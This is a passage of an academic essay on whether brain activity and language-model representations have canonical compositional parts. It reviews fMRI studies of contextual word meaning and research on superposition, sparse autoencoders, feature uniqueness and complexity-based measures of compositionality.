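Gao, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Context free and context-dependent conceptual representation in the brain*, looked in the brain for both fixed meanings and meanings that depend on context, as when "apple" suggests cake in a kitchen but laptops next to a keyboard. In a scanner, 28 people read 192 pairs of nouns, one word at a time, and decided whether the two nouns in each pair were related. The pairs ranged from "dog" and "leash" to "dog" and "keyboard", and people judged about half of them related.

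The researchers used word2vec for fixed meanings because it gives "leash" the same list of numbers after any word. They used ELMo for contextual meanings because it is a language model whose list for a word depends on the words around it. They then removed from ELMo's contextual lists whatever its context-free lists could predict, so that only the effect of context remained.

The fixed meaning of the first word fitted activity in the left supramarginal gyrus, a region near the angular gyrus, only when people judged the pair unrelated. The contextual meaning of the second word fitted activity in the left frontal cortex, the angular gyrus and part of the left anterior temporal lobe, but only when people judged the words related.

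The supramarginal gyrus helps people keep words in short-term memory, and Gao and colleagues suggest that participants were holding the first word in mind while they decided. The signal may have faded because people had less need to hold that word once they found a link, rather than because the link replaced the word's fixed meaning with a contextual one. Finding a fit in one set of pairs but not the other is also weaker evidence of a difference than comparing the two sets directly.

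The contextual result is also less specific to particular regions than the list suggests. When Gao and colleagues averaged brain responses over large networks, contextual meaning fitted the responses in all four networks they tested, including one whose regions aren't usually activated by tasks about meaning.

Even if brain responses fit ELMo perfectly, that wouldn't count against fixed word meanings. ELMo starts with a fixed list for each word and computes the contextual lists from these, so its list for "leash" after "dog" follows from the two words' fixed lists and a fixed procedure. As with "cut the grass", a phrase can be compositional even if a word's meaning shifts.

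### Changed words or a different rule

The CEREBRA model is designed to measure how much each word's meaning shifts. In *How the Brain Dynamically Constructs Sentence-Level Meanings From Word-Level Features*, Aguirre-Celis and Miikkulainen (2022) describe each word by 66 features, such as colour, loudness and fear. Volunteers had rated how strongly they associated each feature with each word. The brain data came from 11 people who each read 240 sentences 12 times in a scanner.

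The scans covered whole sentences, so the researchers estimated the response to each word by averaging the scans of every sentence that contained it. Their estimate for "mouse" came from two sentences, one about a mouse running into a forest and one about a man seeing a dead mouse, so it includes some of the response to forests and death.

A small network learned to predict these word patterns from the features. The model predicts the scan for a sentence by averaging the patterns for its words, then compares the prediction with the real scan. It keeps the network's connections fixed and adjusts the words' features until the prediction matches the scan or the features reach their limits. The adjusted features are meant to represent the words' meanings in that sentence.

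Some of the changes are easy to interpret. In a sentence about a mayor listening to a voter, "listened" gains features to do with faces, speech and communication. In a sentence about a patient listening to a loud television, it gains features to do with vision and unpleasantness.

But the method assumes that any difference between the average and the scan comes from changed word meanings. Suppose two words have the values 2 and 4 on some scale. Their average is 3, but the measured response is 8. CEREBRA could fit this response by changing the words' values to 7 and 9. A brain that multiplied the original values would also produce 8, without any change in the words' meanings. We can't tell from the scan which happened, and some of the difference might be noise.

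Aguirre-Celis and Miikkulainen report that a word's features are more similar to those of the other words in its sentence after adjustment than before, with the average correlation rising from 0.32 to 0.39. They interpret this as evidence that words take on one another's features. However, they use the same error to adjust every word in a sentence, which could make the words' features more alike even if the error were noise.

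The behavioural test is more independent. People read sentences such as "The politician celebrated at the hotel" and judged whether particular features of a word became stronger, weaker or stayed the same. Three people answered all 3,600 questions, and another 24 shared a fourth set of answers. Any two sets agreed only 47 per cent of the time on average, so the researchers used the questions with more agreement:

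| Questions | Number | CEREBRA | Always answering "stronger" |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four sets agree | 631 | 77% | 68% |
| At least three sets agree | 1,966 | 55% | 45% |

Aguirre-Celis and Miikkulainen found that the direction of a feature's change predicted people's answers poorly because some features nearly always increased, so they had to measure each change relative to the changes in other words, or in the same word elsewhere. They also chose the cut-off for "stronger" to match the human answers as closely as possible. The random model they used for comparison had the same advantage, so the cut-off doesn't explain the whole difference.

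CEREBRA therefore seems to capture something about how people understand words in context. But the test doesn't show how much of that came from the brain scans, because the model also started with detailed human ratings of the words. A better comparison would be a model that used the ratings without the scans.

### Separate spaces for words and sentences

The rules in the compound study give words and phrases the same kind of list. In *Two models of meaning*, Venhuizen and Brouwer (2025) think this is a mistake. "Bar" and "restaurant" are similar as words, since both are places that serve food and drink. But "Mike has just entered the bar" and "Mike has just entered the restaurant" describe situations that can't both hold.

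They therefore propose one space for word meanings and another for the meanings of utterances. Their model represents a full sentence as a list with a 1 for each possible situation in which it is true and a 0 for each in which it is false. Suppose there are four situations, and "Mike enters the bar" is (1, 1, 0, 0) and "Mike orders cola" is (1, 0, 1, 0). Multiplying the lists entry by entry gives (1, 0, 0, 0), the one situation in which both are true. An unfinished sentence such as "The bartender brings" can have values between 0 and 1.

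Multiplication joins whole sentences in this model, but a trained network adds each new word in two steps:

word meaning = retrieve(word, context)

new utterance meaning = integrate(word meaning, context)

The context is mainly what the listener has understood so far. The mapping from words to utterances is continuous, so meanings can vary by degrees. It is also non-linear, so a change in a word's meaning needn't have a proportional effect.

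Venhuizen and Brouwer say their proposal is still consistent with compositionality, and formally this is largely right. Both steps use the context, which the weaker, contextual version of the principle allows. The ordinary version can hold too if we treat the sentence so far as one part and the new word as the other. The word's fixed meaning is then everything the first step would retrieve for it in different contexts.

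The network could still fail the substitution test, however. It passes the activity of an inner layer from one word to the next, and a later layer turns that activity into the utterance's meaning. Two sentence beginnings might have the same meaning at the later layer but different activity at the inner one, so the same next word could produce different meanings. Venhuizen and Brouwer can avoid this by counting a sentence's effect on what follows as part of its meaning, much as Groenendijk and Stokhof did for the man in the park.

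Under this proposal, meaning is still compositional, but a word need not contribute the same content every time, and a mapping learned by the network replaces explicit rules of grammar. Compositionality as a formal principle permits almost any mapping, so the proposal's scientific content lies in its claims about the brain.

Some of those claims concern electrical signals at the scalp. About 400 milliseconds after an unexpected word, such as "socks" in "He spread the warm bread with socks", a signal called the N400 is larger than usual. The difference disappears if the story has already mentioned someone looking for socks. Venhuizen and Brouwer conclude that context helps the brain retrieve the word's meaning. This supports the first step of their model, but context can make a meaning easier to retrieve without changing it.

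### What a scan can leave out

The voxels in the compound experiments were about 3 to 3.5 millimetres wide, so each contained a very large number of neurons. If one group of neurons in a voxel fires for "boat" in "party boat" and a different group fires equally strongly for it in "boat house", the voxel's response to "boat" is the same in both phrases. fMRI can't detect the change in neurons, but recordings of individual cells can, like those of the patients' cells that responded to Jackie Chan.

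Averaging can also make separate words look combined. If some neurons in a voxel respond only to "party" and others only to "boat", their total will fit the addition rule perfectly, although no neuron combines the two words. Ciapparelli and colleagues therefore treat addition as a baseline and not as evidence of combination. fMRI is also slow, so the response to each word can blur into the response to the phrase.

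The lists from text reflect how people use words in writing, so they may leave out what a thing looks or feels like. If a rule fails, it may be wrong, or it may be right about the brain but applied to the wrong word meanings. Ciapparelli and colleagues mention a version of the learned rule that used information from images. It explained how quickly people process compounds beyond what the text version could.

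A successful prediction does not show that the brain contains the parts that researchers used to make it. Researchers train the rule to reproduce the text program's list for "swordfish" from the lists for "sword" and "fish". To the extent that it succeeds, it will also predict the activity of a region that stores "swordfish" as a single unit, with no separate part for "sword". Ciapparelli and colleagues tried to separate stored meanings from combined ones using 45 familiar phrases, but found no significant fit for either, perhaps because they used so few phrases.

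Testing with new phrases would rule out a stored meaning for the whole phrase, but the parts of the brain response might still not match the words. In the earlier two-unit code for John and Mary, knowing who loves whom is enough to predict the activity of both units, but neither unit stands for the person loved.

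## Whether there is one correct decomposition

Fodor thought that sentences and thoughts have one correct division into parts, their canonical decomposition. Researchers who predict the brain's response to "party boat" from its two words have chosen the parts in advance. Someone who starts from recordings has to find the parts in the activity itself, and the same data can be divided in many ways.

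Suppose two neurons fire at rates of 3 and 1, and that the direction (1, 0) stands for "cat" and (0, 1) for "car". The pattern is then three parts cat and one part car, but it also divides in another way:

(3, 1) = 3(1, 0) + 1(0, 1)

(3, 1) = 2(1, 1) + 1(1, −1).

The same activity can be described as three parts "cat" and one part "car", or as two parts "cat plus car" and one part "cat minus car". In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) say that "cat" and "car" seem to be real features, while the other two seem to be mixtures, but they found the distinction hard to define.

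If later stages only compute weighted sums of their inputs, we can't use them to tell which decomposition is correct. Let n₁ and n₂ be the two firing rates, and suppose a later stage computes 2n₁ + n₂, which is 7. If a₁ and a₂ are the amounts of "cat plus car" and "cat minus car", then n₁ = a₁ + a₂ and n₂ = a₁ − a₂, so the same stage computes 3a₁ + a₂, which is also 7. Elhage and colleagues point out that a model behaves identically if one applies almost any linear transformation to its word representations and undoes it in the connections that read them.

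Calling one division correct would require a further reason. That division might use fewer parts to describe each pattern of activity, give the shortest description of all the patterns together, or be the one the system itself uses.

### Few parts at a time

A collection of patterns can give a reason to prefer "cat" and "car", even though a single pattern can't. Suppose the neurons produce (3, 0), (0, 2), (5, 0) and (0, 4). Each is a multiple of "cat" or "car" alone, but needs both of the mixed directions, (1, 1) and (1, −1). For example, (3, 0) is 1.5(1, 1) + 1.5(1, −1). If most texts mention neither cats nor cars and few mention both, dividing the activity into "cat" and "car" will require the fewest parts per text.

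Sparseness also lets a network represent more features than it has neurons, which Elhage and colleagues call superposition. They trained small networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network represented only the two most important. When each feature was absent 90 per cent of the time, the network represented all five as directions arranged in a pentagon, with some interference between them. Superposition would explain why single neurons in language models respond to several unrelated things, but it leaves open whether the directions have stable meanings.

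Researchers look for such directions with sparse autoencoders. An autoencoder of this kind takes a pattern of activity x, computes how much of each feature it contains, and rebuilds the pattern from those amounts:

a = σ(Ex + e)

x̂ = Da + d.

E and e are the learned weights and offsets of the encoder, and a is the list of amounts, one for each feature. The function σ sets negative amounts to zero, and in some versions it keeps only the k largest. Each column of D is the direction of one feature, d is another learned offset, and x̂ is the rebuilt pattern. Training adjusts all of these to make

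|x − x̂|² + λS(a)

as small as possible. The first term is the error in rebuilding the pattern. S(a) is a penalty for using many features or large amounts, and λ determines how much the penalty matters. Versions that keep the k largest amounts don't need the penalty.

### When sparseness determines the parts

Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved that sparse data can have only one division into parts. They assume that every pattern is exactly x = Da, where D holds the directions of m features and at most k of the amounts in a are not zero. Two further conditions are enough for uniqueness:

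- No two different lists of amounts, each with at most k non-zero entries, produce the same pattern.
- For every possible combination of k features, the data include at least k + 1 patterns, with the amounts varying randomly.

Then any other set of m directions that can rebuild every pattern from at most k parts must contain the same directions, though their order and scale may differ.

The condition on lists of amounts can easily fail. If we add a third direction, (1, 1), to "cat" and "car" and allow two parts per pattern, (3, 1) can be written as both 3(1, 0) + 1(0, 1) and 2(1, 0) + 1(1, 1). If we allow only one part per pattern, each pattern has only one list of amounts, because it lies along one of three separate lines.

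The condition on the data can also be hard to meet, because the data must include every combination of features. With 10 features, two at a time, there are 45 combinations, and 135 patterns are enough. With 49,152 features, 42 at a time, there are more than 10¹⁴⁵ combinations, so no collection of texts could include them all. A smaller sample might still determine the parts, but this theorem doesn't guarantee it.

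Hillar and Sommer were also interested in how brain areas communicate. One area often sends signals to another through relatively few neurons, which compresses the signals. If the original activity is sparse enough, the receiving area could learn the sender's features from the compressed signals without knowing how the sender encoded them. Hillar and Sommer cite tests on photographs in which features learned after compression responded to the same edge-like patterns as features learned from the full images.

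*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) says it is poorly understood whether sparse autoencoders learn directions that meet conditions of this kind. It also says that their encoders, which do little more than compute weighted sums, may be too simple to find how much of each direction is present, even when the directions are known. Results for special cases are more encouraging. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) gives conditions under which one type of autoencoder can identify the true features. One condition is that the features' directions are nearly at right angles to each other. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that sparse autoencoders fully recover the true features when almost every input contains at most one of them.

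*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that sparseness can also fail to determine the parts. Suppose a network's activity varies only along one line, through patterns such as (4, 0, 0) and (6, 0, 0), but the autoencoder is allowed to use two features at once. It can rebuild the first pattern perfectly as 2(1, 10, 0) + 2(1, −10, 0), or as 2(1, 0, 10) + 2(1, 0, −10). The features in one solution are almost unrelated to those in the other, and neither solution includes a feature along the line itself. Because the two features in each pair always occur together, the mistake can't be detected from the data.

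### Einstein in pieces

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no feature in it can be divided further). They mainly compared eight autoencoders, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features, all trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model.

To test for completeness, the researchers used a method called stitching, which adds features from a larger autoencoder to a smaller one. If the smaller one then reconstructs the network's activity more accurately, the added feature contained information it lacked. If the error grows, the smaller one already had that information, which is now added twice, so the researchers swap the new feature for its old counterparts instead. Testing every combination would take too long, so they sorted the new features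 by the cosine similarity between each one's direction and that of its closest match in the smaller autoencoder. Features that scored below about 0.7 usually reduced the error. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest autoencoder, 657 had no close match in the smallest, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure".

Some features in the larger autoencoders resembled several features in a smaller one, as if they were combinations of them. Leask and colleagues explain this with an example of three colours and three shapes. An autoencoder with six features can represent a blue square with two active features, "blue" and "square". One with nine features can have a feature for every combination, so a blue square needs only one. The pressure for sparseness therefore favours combinations over their parts whenever the autoencoder has enough features to represent them.

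They trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 feature directions of one of the larger autoencoders to break up such combinations. This "meta-autoencoder" had 2,304 features and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. The feature for Albert Einstein divided into pieces including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Given only descriptions of the pieces, GPT-4o mini, another language model, picked the right original feature from five options 73 per cent of the time.

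That is good evidence that many features have meaningful pieces, but weaker evidence that they consist only of those pieces. "Scientist", "Germany" and "famous person" describe Max Planck as well as Einstein. The meta-autoencoder accounted for only 55 per cent of the variation in the directions, and what distinguishes Einstein could be in the remaining 45 per cent. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single size of autoencoder gives a complete set of atomic features. They studied only two language models and are uncertain whether canonical units exist.

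Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested uniqueness more directly. They trained pairs of autoencoders on the same network with the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting values. They then matched the features in each pair to maximise total similarity, once by comparing encoders and once by comparing decoders. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Autoencoders with about 32,000 features trained on a small model, Pythia 160M, shared 42 per cent of their features. Those with about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30 per cent.

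Some of the unshared features were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its closest match in the other autoencoder was unrelated. Even after nine runs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of a typical autoencoder's features appeared in none of the others. But the amount of disagreement depends a good deal on the method. Autoencoders with an older type of sparseness penalty agreed more, and earlier studies of smaller autoencoders on GPT-2 had found over 90 per cent agreement.

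### Atoms and molecules

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) try to restore the idea that language models have one set of basic features. They assume that the model's activity is a sum of at most K features from a large set. They prove that if the model's inputs are varied enough, no other set, however large, can rebuild every pattern exactly with fewer than K features per input. A different set of the same size must use more than K for some inputs, and a smaller set must use at least 2K. Hillar and Sommer's theorem covers only sets of the same size.

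This doesn't contradict the blue square example, where a set of nine features needed fewer active at once than a set of six. The theorem assumes that the amounts of colour and shape vary independently. A mixture of three parts blue to one part square then lies in a different direction from a mixture of one part blue to three parts square, so a single "blue square" feature can't rebuild both. If colours and shapes are only ever present or absent, a single feature can rebuild every blue square, and the theorem no longer applies.

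Peng and colleagues say that the theorem doesn't prove that atomic features exist. They use a second theorem to predict that an autoencoder too small to hold every atom will find the most common ones first, if it can use the right number of features at once. Those atoms should then reappear in every larger autoencoder. In tests on two models that turn text into lists of numbers, about 70 per cent of the directions in autoencoders with 4,096 features had matches in all five larger autoencoders, the largest of which had 131,072 features.

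They also compared autoencoders trained on five collections of text. Any two autoencoders shared between 26 and 59 per cent of their directions. Some of the collections overlapped, which would raise these figures. But when a standard method that finds the directions of greatest variation was applied to the same pairs of collections, at most 15 per cent of the directions were shared, and usually almost none.

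The theory also explains why features seem to split as autoencoders grow. Suppose the atoms are "pet", "dog" and "cat", and every text about a dog or a cat is also about a pet. An autoencoder with room for one feature learns roughly "pet". With room for two, it learns the combinations "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", which Peng and colleagues call molecules, and no single feature responds to all pets. With room for three, it can learn each atom separately, so "pet" should come back. They found this pattern in a feature that responded to words beginning with "a", which faded in medium-sized autoencoders and returned in the largest. The feature no longer faded when they let the smaller autoencoders use more features at once. Some of the splitting that Leask and colleagues took as evidence against canonical units may therefore come from forcing autoencoders to use too few features at once.

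The 70 per cent figure is consistent with Paulo and Belrose's 30 per cent because it comes from much smaller autoencoders and requires a match only in the decoder. Paulo and Belrose also found more agreement between smaller autoencoders. A cosine of 0.7 also allows two atoms to count as the same when their directions are about 45 degrees apart. That is far closer than chance in a space with thousands of dimensions, but it is still a loose standard.

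The hierarchy creates a more basic difficulty. If "dog" never occurs without "pet", the data lack some of the combinations that the uniqueness theorem requires. The pattern 3 pet + 1 dog can also be written as 4 pet + 1 (dog − pet), which has the same number of parts. Peng and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that the features in both versions respond to exactly the same texts. The theory can then determine which texts contain the feature "dog", but not the feature's direction. The direction matters to anyone who wants to add it to a model's activity, because adding "dog" and adding "dog − pet" will have different effects.

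Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, also speak of atomic units but mean something less demanding. A unit is atomic if an explanation assigns credit to it without dividing it further. Units and concepts should match one to one, with no concept missing and no unit unused, and only a few units should be active at a time. Whether a set of units meets this standard depends on which concepts one wants to explain and in how much detail, much as Egan thinks content depends on what the scientist wants to explain. Zhang and Wang evaluated hundreds of autoencoders and found that the features that contributed most to the activity were harder to interpret and more redundant than the rest, which averaging over all features equally had hidden.

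### The shortest description

Sparseness counts the parts in each pattern but ignores the cost of having a large set of parts to choose from. Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality*, count both. They start from Kolmogorov complexity, written K, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. For a set of patterns Z, such as a network's responses to many images, they assume that the shortest program first describes each pattern by a "sentence" in an invented language and then turns the sentences back into patterns. Its length is

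K(Z) = K(p) + K(W | p) + K(f) + K(Z | W, f).

W is the set of sentences, p specifies how common each sentence is, and f is the rule that turns a sentence into a pattern. The last term is the cost of correcting whatever the rule gets wrong. The best p, W and f are those that make the total as short as possible, so the parts come from the patterns and not from the scientist. The degree of compositionality is then

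C(Z) = K(Z) / [K(f) + K(Z | W, f)].

It is high when the patterns are varied but a short rule can build them from their parts.

Suppose 1,000 images show one of eight colours in one of eight shapes, and each pattern has 20 numbers that take 10 bits each. Naming one of the 64 combinations takes 6 bits, so the sentences take 6,000 bits in all. If ten of the numbers depend only on colour and the other ten only on shape, the rule needs eight entries for colours and eight for shapes, at 100 bits each. If every combination has its own unrelated pattern, the rule is a table of 64 entries at 200 bits each. Now suppose colour and shape determine the pattern except in four combinations, which behave like idioms and need entries of their own. Leaving out the small remaining costs, the scores are:

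| Patterns | Sentences (bits) | Rule (bits) | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape separate | 6,000 | 1,600 | 4.75 |
| Separate, with four exceptions | 6,000 | 2,400 | 3.5 |
| Every combination unrelated | 6,000 | 12,800 | 1.47 |

This is a good answer to Zadrozny's lookup tables. A table still counts as a rule, but it scores low because it is long. Parts with completely fixed contributions are the extreme case, and parts that depend somewhat on their neighbours score lower without failing outright.

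Judging divisions by brevity can also make it a matter of degree whether one is canonical. In the first row, dividing by colour and shape saves 11,200 bits compared with a table of wholes, so brevity strongly favours that division. If "cat" and "car" vary evenly and independently, describing them as "cat plus car" and "cat minus car" might take only a few more bits, or none. A difference of a few bits means little, because the length of the shortest program also depends slightly on the programming language. The score C depends only on the best description, so a set of patterns could score highly even if another division gives a description almost as short.

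The score has other limits. It rises with the number of images, because the sentences grow longer while the rule stays the same. With 10,000 images the first row would score 38.5, so scores are comparable only between sets of the same size. Patterns that vary smoothly also score low, because sentences made of separate symbols can only approximate them. A rat's position, encoded by one unit for distance east and another for distance north, would score low even though it has two clear parts. Elmoznino and colleagues suggest that a continuous version of the score is possible. Nobody can compute the shortest program exactly, and the researchers checked the definition of C(Z) on artificial patterns whose rules they knew.

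Even a perfect estimate would describe only the patterns, not how the system uses them. Later stages might treat all 64 patterns as unrelated, even though the patterns can be described much more briefly by colour and shape.

### The parts that the system uses

Later stages single out some directions once they do more than weigh and add. Many artificial neurons have a threshold that turns any value below zero into zero, so (3, −1) becomes (3, 0). But (3, −1) is also 1(1, 1) + 2(1, −1), and applying the threshold to the amounts 1 and 2 would change nothing, because both are positive. Elhage and colleagues say that such a layer has a privileged basis, meaning the network treats the directions of its individual neurons differently from other directions. A privileged basis favors features that line up with neurons, but superposition can still prevent this alignment.

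de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, tested whether single units in 12 language models carry anything that a random direction would not. They matched each unit in one model to the most similar unit in another, using some sentences to find the match and other sentences to measure the correlation. They then rotated one model's axes at random, which leaves every distance between patterns unchanged, and repeated the test. The average correlation fell from 0.27 to 0.25. The change is small, but it occurred in all 12 comparisons.

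The correlation between single units and fMRI voxels also fell after rotation, from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in another. Since a voxel pools many neurons, this can't show that single neurons in the brain resemble single units in a model. In nearly every comparison, some other rotation would have matched better than the original axes, which is why de Varda and colleagues call the axes only partially canonical. They cite similar findings by Khosla and co-workers for vision, hearing and the sensory cortex. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proposes that the constraints of the task produce such axes, which could explain why networks trained to see develop units tuned to edges, like neurons in V1. Methods that compare only distances, like Laakso and Cottrell's, can't detect whether two systems share axes.

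Experimenters can test which directions a later stage uses by changing the activity. Suppose a stage responds to n₁ + n₂, the sum of two neurons' firing rates. Moving the activity from (3, 1) to (4, 0) doesn't affect the stage, but moving it to (4, 2) does. These results show that the stage responds to the sum of the rates but not to their difference, which experimenters couldn't learn by recording from the two neurons alone.

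Causal tests may leave more than one possible division. A common test replaces one part of the activity for a first input with the same part from a second input, then checks whether the output changes as predicted. Suppose the output is n₁ + n₂, and the activity (n₁, n₂) is (3, 1) for the first input and (6, 2) for the second. If the parts are n₁ and n₂, replacing n₁ gives (6, 1), and the output is 7, as predicted. If the parts are instead the patterns (1, 1) and (1, −1), their amounts are 2 and 1 for the first input and 4 and 2 for the second. Replacing the amount of (1, 1) gives 4(1, 1) + 1(1, −1) = (5, 3), and the output is 8, again as predicted. Both divisions pass every test of this kind. One could prefer the second because a single part accounts for the whole effect, but this adds a preference for simplicity to the causal test.

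In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in trained networks small enough to check every candidate. One network computed whether two inputs differ, as the unit r does. A network could do this by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or by checking for each of the two mismatches separately. Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms on the network, and both passed the replacement test perfectly, each in several different sets of neurons. When they instead looked for parts of the network that could do the whole computation alone, they found many, each with several consistent interpretations.

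These networks had only a few neurons and four possible inputs, so there were few ways to tell the candidates apart. If a network used the same parts for many tasks, each candidate would have to pass more tests, although a larger network would also have more candidates. Méloux and colleagues consider whether an explanation that correctly predicts the effects of interventions may be good enough, even if it isn't unique. That would be a reasonable standard for controlling a network. Accepting it would mean giving up on a single correct decomposition, but the parts wouldn't be arbitrary, because many other divisions fail the tests.

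### Telling a failed method from missing parts

Paulo and Belrose's result is the clearest evidence that current autoencoders don't produce a single decomposition, but it is weak evidence that no single correct one exists. They attribute the disagreement to how autoencoders learn. Training improves the features in small steps and can stop at a solution that no small step improves, even if a better one exists, so two runs that stop at different solutions could both have missed the best one. Hillar and Sommer's guarantee also applies only when the features rebuild the patterns exactly, which sparse autoencoders never do.

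A fairer test would begin with artificial activity built from known parts, with realistic noise and as many combinations of parts as real texts provide. If a method recovered those parts on every run but found different parts on different runs for a real network, that would be evidence against canonical parts in that network. Peng and colleagues found in simulations that autoencoders recover many more atoms than their theorem guarantees. But their simulated data contained atoms by design, so this result shows that the method can work if atoms exist.

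Researchers can also change the network to suit the method. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review that calls uniqueness "a stubborn issue" for sparse autoencoders, describes training a language model further while requiring its activity to be a sparse combination of features from a fixed autoencoder. The model largely keeps its abilities, and its activity then has a unique division. This could make networks easier to understand, but it gives the network canonical parts without showing whether it had them before. Even if the set of directions were unique, what each one represents could change, since a direction that separates true answers from false ones can reverse during a conversation.

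Some neural codes have no canonical axes for any method to find. Suppose a population represents the direction a rat is facing as a point on a circle, and the rat faces every direction equally often. Rotating the axes in the plane of the circle leaves the patterns as sparse as before and their description about as long. If later stages respond to every direction alike, the choice of axes makes no difference to them either. The plane itself can still be canonical, since the rest of the brain might read it as a unit and use other directions in activity space for other things. If the rat's food were always to the north and later stages came to respond to north in a special way, one axis in the plane would stand out too.
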